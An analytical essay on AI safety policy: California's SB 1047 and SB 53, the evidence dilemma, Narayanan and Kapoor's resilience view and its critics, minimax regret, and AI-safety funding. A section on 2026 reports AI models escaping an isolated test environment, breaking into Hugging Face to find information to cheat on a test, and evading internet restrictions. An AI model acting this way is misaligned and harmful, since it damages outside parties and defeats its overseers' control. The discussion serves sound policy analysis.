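State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California bill that Lofgren's group opposed, in February 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of advanced models would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have required outside audits, statements of compliance and incident reports, according to the California Legislature's summary.

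Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also thought the bill could create a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

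An analysis of a trajectory is a kind of forecast, so Newsom was willing to act on predictions as long as they rested on measurements. Wiener rejected any suggestion that his bill lacked empirical support. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he pointed out that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write the bill. Their expertise is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't provide the measurements Newsom had asked for.

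Newsom asked three experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study, which became Bommasani and colleagues' report of June 2025. The report argues that policymakers should use theory as well as observed harm. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The example is sound, but it makes AI forecasts look better grounded than they are, because physicists had a tested theory to predict from.

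The report's better evidence comes from tests of AI models. In the nine months after the veto, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close enough to a dangerous level of cyberattack ability to trigger the company's early-warning alert. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards. These were measurements of AI's trajectory, much as Newsom had requested, although the companies made many of them themselves.

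Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a narrower bill than its predecessor that attempts to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

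| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Give it to the attorney general | Publish it |
| Outside audit | Yes | No, but disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut down a model | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, normally within 15 days |
| Legal consequences | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Civil penalties for violating the law's own requirements |

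In Casper and colleagues' terms, Wiener kept most of the process rules and dropped the most demanding requirements. The expert report probably influenced this choice, since the legislature cites it in the law's findings. But Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, and a weaker bill was more likely to get it, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

SB 53 leaves out one of the experts' main recommendations, an approach of "trust but verify". They had argued that independent checks on energy companies could have exposed the danger of climate change earlier. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. So a law meant to produce evidence depends heavily on what companies say about themselves.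 Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires outside safety audits.

### Too early or too late

The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that adopt rules on weak evidence may find that the rules are useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden gain in AI's abilities may leave them unprepared, or make the harm impossible to prevent. The 2026 edition also warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

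David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that would be easy to correct later.

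Bommasani and colleagues give the internet as an example. Its designers wrote the basic rules for a small community of users who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were warning about the security of computer systems. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and commercial users built on top of them. The example supports early action, but the designers would have had to make the network less open before anyone knew what people would use it for, and a more secure network might have spread more slowly.

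For AI, the cost of delay depends on how fast the technology changes. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, and a law takes L months to go from draft to effect, the length grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months and a law takes two years, that length will grow 64-fold in that time. Legislators who began drafting when AI could do one-hour tasks would see their law take effect when AI could do 64-hour tasks, which take eight working days. If the length doubled every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold. Two years is a realistic estimate, since Transformer assumed 24 months for legislation after a dangerous ability appeared, and SB 53 took effect nearly 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

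The EU took much longer, with more than five years between proposal and enforcement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would have grown about 500-fold over that period.

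These figures do not mean that AI becomes 64 or 500 times as dangerous, because longer tasks may add little to some risks and defenders can use the same systems. A law can also remain useful if it requires developers to assess their newest model's abilities, instead of listing the dangers known when legislators wrote it. The time between the first clear warning and serious harm matters most, because waiting is safe only if that period is long enough to pass a law and put the safeguards in place.

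The AI Act also shows the drawback of acting too early. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or medical care, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added rules for these models before they passed the Act. If they had passed the original proposal within a year, the law would have largely missed the most important new systems, and Europe would have had to start amending it almost at once.

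SB 1047 might have become outdated too. It relied partly on training compute, and Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress after the veto came from computing power that models use after training. SB 53 has the same weakness, but the state must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year. These reviews make the law easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted, although the legislature still has to act on the resulting recommendations.

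### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped what was supposed to be an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that they were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had got into three outside organisations during tests. In September an OpenAI agent still in training also got around restrictions on its internet access.

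The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But a year earlier, the evidence for some risks, including AI-assisted hacking and loss of control, had been only partial.

Published analyses had described this kind of event. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote about models that exploit loopholes in a task to get a better score, and warned that such behaviour might foreshadow later harm. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. None of these sources gave a date or likelihood for a break-in, so they can't count as accurate forecasts. The California experts also missed an important weakness when they mentioned isolated testing environments as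 one way in which AI differs from the early internet, because the isolation failed in July.

The lawsuit that followed is further evidence that the danger was known, since neither side claims it was unforeseeable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his argument that the break-in was a predictable result of putting growth ahead of safety, and that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the problem.

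Bonta's use of the company's past warnings also illustrates the incentive to keep quiet that worries Casper and colleagues. A company that publicly warns of a danger may later have to explain to a court why it did not do more about that danger. If the law required every developer to assess and disclose the danger, none could protect itself by staying silent.

People disagree about what the incident is evidence of. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the word "rogue" because the models were carrying out an assigned task with a badly designed reward. She also thinks few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. On this view, the incident was a failure of ordinary security engineering, which makes it weaker evidence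 that AI will develop goals of its own. The case for regulating how companies run such tests is hardly affected, because Hugging Face was broken into either way.

Some preparation existed, but it had gaps. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. OpenAI had a framework for dangerous cyber abilities, and tightened its controls in August. California had a system for reporting "critical safety incidents", but that term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is at least debatable whether the intrusion qualified. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while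 models are being trained or tested.

The companies responded faster than governments did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident, it announced a much broader pause on other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Anthropic suspended some of its cyber tests for several weeks. Later in September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

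Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would not cover the event that prompted it.

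One interpretation of these months is that the break-ins persuaded people whom forecasts had not, and there is good evidence for it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but was asking for stricter rules two years later. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. If this interpretation is right, advocates of waiting can point out that a warning came before a catastrophe and that politicians noticed it.

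The other interpretation is that earlier analysis made the response possible, because people who had spent years thinking about such events had proposals ready when one happened. The central requirement of the Kill Switch Act, that developers be able to turn off their models, was already in SB 1047. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June 2026, a month before the break-in. Anthropic's draft bill was a legal version of a proposal the company had published, also in June. The state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws were among those who called in September for a pact between the companies.

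The two interpretations are compatible, and the dates support both. The break-ins appear to have made AI safety a higher political priority, while earlier work supplied much of what politicians then proposed. But the incidents were not the only cause of the change. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that a bipartisan group of senators was working on a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears about AI. They were responding to a warning about the future as well as to events. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared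 mostly about the data centres.

It was also fortunate that the warning concerned cyberattacks, which can cause small incidents that kill no one before they cause large ones. An engineered virus might not give such a warning, because the first release could be the disaster. A government that concludes from the events of 2026 that it can wait for an incident would be assuming that other dangers will also start with small incidents.

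Legislation was slow even after a warning. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had still not acted on the main federal proposals. At a rate of one doubling every four months, more than one doubling had already passed. The Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump opposes measures that he thinks could hold the industry back. Bonta is suing under California's existing laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, much as prosecutors used an existing computer-crime law against Morris when there were no rules for the internet.

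California's SB 53 will soon provide a small test of how well a government can correct its early choices. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The summary may leave out the Hugging Face break-in if officials decide that it did not meet the law's definition of such an incident. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not of its definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to correct that definition without a review to prompt it.

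## Deciding while people disagree about the risk

People would still disagree about how dangerous future AI will be even if incident reports were complete. If a government restricts AI, it burdens citizens who consider the danger imaginary, and if it doesn't, it leaves others exposed to what they consider a grave risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the citizens who see no danger have the stronger complaint, because a state must justify restricting people and, in their view, nobody has provided that justification.

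### Reasons that citizens can accept

They first made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Someone who predicts odds for the Kentucky Derby need not explain them, because anyone can ignore them. But an official who acts on a forecaster's probability has to explain it to the public, and needs the forecaster to supply the explanation. The state, they write, "should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they count estimates of AI catastrophe among those beliefs.

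The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar requirement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought citizens should settle fundamental political questions by appealing to common sense and uncontroversial science. But he was mainly concerned with constitutional questions and basic justice, while Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to much more ordinary decisions, such as licensing an AI model.

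The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that the principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. That claim is too strong, because the median answer to at least one version of the question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5%, so no more than half of the respondents to that version can have answered 10% or more.

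Drug approval is a good test of his objection. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She did not know then that the drug caused birth defects, and it harmed thousands of babies in countries that had allowed its sale.

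The FDA's rule seems compatible with the principle. It depends on the belief that some new drugs turn out to be dangerous, which hardly anyone rejects, and doesn't require anyone to believe that a particular drug is dangerous. A law requiring tests of new AI models could rest on the similarly modest belief that some models do things their developers did not intend, which is hard to deny after the break-ins of 2026. A ban on superintelligence would need a far more contested belief.

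Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed FDA-style testing of AI models in June 2026, with government power to block unsafe releases. The comparison with drugs supports the testing better than the blocking. Drug trials measure side effects in people who take the drug, and regulators have decades of trials to learn from. A test can show that an AI model is good at hacking, but officials would still need a risk model to estimate how likely that skill is to lead to a catastrophe, and reasonable people may reject that model.

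The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor meet their own standard. They want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust or entrenching discrimination, and nobody has a precise model of those risks either. Many of their remedies, such as more money for journalism, restrict nobody, which partly answers the question. But they also suggest raising that money by taxing AI companies, which would have to pay even if they reasonably disputed how much harm they had done to journalism.

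The principle also faces a problem when people are exposed to a risk they reject. A company that releases a powerful model relies on its belief that the model is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Unlike patients, who usually choose to take a drug, Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their principle limits the state, which has powers of punishment that companies lack. However, the state already decides which risks people may impose on each other, for instance when it sets speed limits, and it makes the same kind of decision when it permits a dangerous release.

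If everyone had a veto over risks, nobody could drive a car. A usable rule has to depend on how large a risk is, how good the evidence for it is and whether people can avoid it. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the potential damage rises. A government can still set a high bar for restrictions, because it can take a risk seriously by paying for research. The two bars conflict only when the damage could be enormous and only a severe restriction would prevent it.

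### An extraordinary order

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan made the principle easier to apply to particular measures. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admired *AI as Normal Technology* in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but asked what would follow if it was wrong. As they read him, Thompson thinks AI's emerging dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They rank measures by how extraordinary they are. A measure ranks higher if it is precautionary, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal procedure. It also ranks higher if a less restrictive alternative could address the same risk.

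Drug approval has the first mark but hardly the other two, since the company would be responsible for the side effects and Congress passed the law. A month after the essay appeared, the US government issued an order that had all three. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

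The department acted to prevent possible future harm, the burden fell on a developer and its customers, and Congress had no part in the decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described such measures as the "quiet relocation" of decisions about access out of open politics. The administration also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June, as Lawfare reported.

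Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump chose voluntary testing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* describes this choice as a retreat from a licensing regime the administration had briefly considered. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had in effect become compulsory approval. Kapoor and Narayanan had rated voluntary testing fairly low on their scale. The events of June suggest they should rate a measure by how officials use it as well as by its text.

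The June order also supports their warning that restrictions tend to escalate. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. However, a mistaken decision to allow encryption could also have been partly corrected, unlike a mistaken decision to release a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

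The mark about responsibility fits some AI risks better than others. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. But OpenAI was running the test in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, so a law about how companies conduct such tests would burden the right people. The law would also be less precautionary now than a year earlier, because a break-in has happened.

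### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight Institute, they want governments to act before harm occurs so that a shock is less likely to do damage and any damage is less severe. A shock could be the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do. They sort the measures into four groups:

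- General strength: protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
- Capacity to respond: funding research on AI risks, bringing technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers and cooperating with other countries.
- Specific defences: building early-warning systems, helping defenders adopt AI, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers.
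- Wide distribution: encouraging competition and open models, making AI widely available for defence and dividing regulation among several bodies.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these should help whatever AI turns out to be like. The label is slightly too strong, since a government could have spent the money on something else. They recommend the fourth group only cautiously, because wide distribution might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

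One reason to prefer resilience is that people predict AI's social effects badly, so a government that prepares only for the predicted harms will miss others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which the guide says did not happen, while hardly anyone expected chatbots to contribute to delusions in some users.

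Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is cybersecurity. Internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and distributing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they mostly help defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

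They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can have powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation was easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be tracked. Many organisations already know how to build capable AI models, and training costs keep falling, so a government would have to impose ever harsher controls to keep powerful AI scarce. Limiting AI to a few companies could also create a weakness similar to that of the 2000s, when computer worms spread easily partly because so many people used Windows.

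Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that on a platform that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure partly reflects low prices, so it is weak evidence about ability, but it shows how easily users can switch. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence, but Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing.

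A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them, but they might not. Resilience also depends on people doing the necessary work. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a company. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. Until they do, a minister who chooses resilience may get only part of it.

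### Replies from people who think AI is abnormal

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements showed that it would almost certainly miss. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because it depends on choices that nobody has made yet.

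The AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent. Forecasters of nuclear war also face unknown facts that could be decisive, such as what China's leader plans to do about Taiwan. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts the distinction but places AI on the other side of it, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI.

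Both objections have some force, because AI risk involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers may learn from experiments whether a method of controlling AI works, but not whether companies will use it. Calling a risk speculative is not a reason to do nothing. Research that could settle whether a catastrophic risk is zero is probably worth funding, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more of it.

The AI Futures Project compares neglecting speculative risks to how some people viewed Covid-19 in early March 2020. Some extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess, and that being very uncertain is no reason to act as if safety were certain. The argument is right about uncertainty, but the pandemic is a favourable example because officials had case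 counts and a long history of epidemics.

The more important disagreement is whether the recommended defences would work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and ordinary security to control AI even if its goals are faulty. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. It compares relying on them against much more capable AI to using a secure website when a national intelligence agency wants to kill you. An agency facing such enemies also has to make sure its own agents are loyal, which for AI means solving alignment.

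The project also doubts that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond to surprises. If officials suddenly had to tighten sanctions on a terrorist group, they could do so more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair point about how quickly governments can act, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about Windows concerns how much damage a single flaw can do. Spreading AI more widely might therefore limit that damage while slowing the government's response.

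Someone can reject the view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* and still accept much of its policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay neglects the danger of engineered pathogens, which an obedient AI could help a human attacker create. Yet the reply allows that the essay's conclusions about resilience and decentralisation may survive its criticisms. It supports stronger defences because it considers AI so abnormal.

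### Choosing by regret

A method called minimax regret offers a precise way to look for robust policies without using probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have had in that future:

regret(policy, future) = loss(policy, future) − smallest loss in that future

The method recommends the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here is an example with invented losses.

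| Policy | AI stays controllable | AI becomes hard to control | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Release it openly | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Build resilience | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If AI stays controllable, open release is best, with a loss of 1, and the regret is 5 for restriction and 1 for resilience. If AI becomes hard to control, restriction is best, with a loss of 2, and the regret is 8 for open release and 3 for resilience. Resilience is not the best policy in either case, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for restriction and 8 for open release.

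If resilience would lose 9 instead of 5 when AI is hard to control, its worst regret would be 7 and the method would recommend restriction. The recommendation changes once that loss passes 7. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly dispute the size of this loss when they argue with the AI Futures Project about ordinary security. They could also dispute the loss of 2 for restriction. If they are right that powerful AI would spread anyway, restriction's loss might be 8. Resilience's worst regret would then be only 1, if its own loss were still 5.

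None of this uses probabilities, but someone still has to estimate what each policy would do in each future. Making those estimates is AI risk analysis, and it may be as hard as estimating the probabilities. A government that refuses to rely on such analysis cannot fill in the table.

Tokson recommends a simpler rule, maximin, under which officials choose the policy with the best worst outcome. He thinks it supports regulating AI. In the original table, however, maximin favours resilience, whose worst loss is 5, compared with 6 for restriction and 10 for open release. If the worst loss for resilience is 9 instead, maximin favours restriction. So his conclusion also depends on how well the alternatives to regulation would work.

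Ignoring probabilities can lead to a worse choice if people know something about them. If p is the chance that AI becomes hard to control, the expected losses are 6 − 4p for restriction, 1 + 9p for open release and 2 + 3p for resilience. Open release is best if p is below 17%, resilience between 17% and 57%, and restriction above that. Someone confident that p is about 1% therefore has good reason to reject the advice to build resilience, although following it would add less than 1 to their expected loss. If resilience lost 9 instead of 5 when AI is hard to control, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

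Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret recommends. A worldwide ban with losses of 10 and 0, for example, has a worst regret of 9, so the method would not recommend it. But adding the ban lowers the smallest loss in the second future to 0, which raises the worst regret of resilience to 5, the same as for restriction. Politicians who want restriction could therefore make it look better by proposing something more drastic.

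### What the two teams agreed on

In November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, in Asterisk. The statement came out of a two-day workshop where participants from both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

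Their agreement depends on distinguishing "strong AGI" from the AI that comes before it. They use the term for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, they all expect AI to behave much like a normal technology, with gradual adoption and people moving to tasks that AI cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. This concession is valuable because it gives others a way to tell whether the two were wrong.

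The policies they all support are fairly specific:

- Governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have better legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who can understand and track the industry.
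- Researchers should work on alignment, but people should also prepare controls that work if alignment fails.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

Most of these measures produce information or build capacity, like the first three groups of resilience measures, but the rule about critical systems is a precautionary restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it because it depends only on the belief that current AI is unreliable, which both teams share, so they evidently do not object to precaution as such.

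Agreement on these policies has not been enough to enact them nationally. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency, auditing and protection for researchers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that common ground on policy matters more than common beliefs. It also argues that if governments can't manage the relatively easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones. This applies to both sides, since *AI 2040* proposes measures that would require far more of governments than an audit law would.

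Some of the shared predictions may not last. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* writers agreed only "barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* already cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, though the teams may not have had mathematical results in mind.

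### Open models

The joint statement does not mention open models, and no single policy on them suits both futures. If AI stays controllable, open models increase competition, let hospitals and small companies defend themselves, and let independent researchers look for flaws. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August makes a similar case, comparing open models to the open-source software that American companies and the military already depend on. If AI becomes hard to control, an open release could put a dangerous system in so many hands that no government could contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both possibilities. They favour open models for now and want governments to be ready to change policy.

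The AI Futures Project is less hostile to open models than this contrast suggests. It does not want to ban them while leaving companies' own models alone, and it expects the companies' models to become dangerous "long before" open ones do. It would therefore focus on the companies and on treaties between countries. But Kapoor and Narayanan think open models are only months behind. If they are right, a government that waits until a company has a dangerous model would have only months to decide what to do about open ones.

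The two possible mistakes are not equally easy to correct. The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks, but a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. This is a reason to hold back an open release when the evidence is unclear, though not a decisive one, because restrictions can also have lasting effects. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order did damage to foreign customers' trust in American AI that will be hard to repair, and customers who have rebuilt their products around a Chinese model may not return.

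An American restriction on open models would also leave Z.ai free to publish its own. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the registration by the end of 2025. An agreement to test open models for a few specific dangers would therefore extend what both countries already do in some form. The tests would have to come before release, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards, although a bad result could still warn defenders.

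## Whether AI risk analysis is an industry with interests of its own

Many companies that argue about open models have money at stake. A company that rents out computing power gains when more customers run open models, while one that sells access to its own models gains when governments restrict open ones. Critics say that the people who warn about AI also have interests, and that governments should therefore trust their analyses less.

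David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, made the best-known version of this charge in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and calls the result a "top down" movement.

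Sacks's charge that such a complex exists combines several claims, and some of them are true. Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses it too quickly in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* when he refers to Sacks's "hallucinations" about it.

### Money and people

The largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map is Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. This one funder may therefore spend about as much in a year as Weiss-Blatt had counted for all the donors together.

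Only a small part of this money pays for forecasts. The Manifold forecaster who wants donors to stop funding forecasting estimates the amount at tens of millions of dollars a year, and suspects that the funding continues because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million in one round of grants for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, but has since closed its forecasting fund. The closure is slight evidence against the cultural explanation, although the organisation's other funds can still pay for forecasts.

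By a rough count from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The forecasting groups were small, with about 20 people at Epoch AI, five at the AI Futures Project and three at AI Impacts. The count leaves out academics who don't use the label "AI safety", and probably includes some people who spend much of their time on other things.

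These sums are small beside the cost of building AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the computing cost of training one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for that year might have paid for one training run. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning enough revenue to cover Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026 in under four days.

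The two sides are closer in political funding. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. That is less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year, but the group can spend it on elections, while much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to research and training. Sacks is right that the money behind AI safety could affect public debate, but his own side is also well funded.

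### Who gains from alarm

Federal agencies have little interest in funding research on how to keep advanced AI under control, so most non-profits in the field depend on donors who already worry about that risk. A group that found the danger slight might have trouble renewing its grants. Some evidence suggests that donors tolerate such findings. Coefficient Giving has commissioned work from the Forecasting Research Institute, which published superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. But outsiders cannot count the studies that researchers never proposed because they expected donors to dislike the results.

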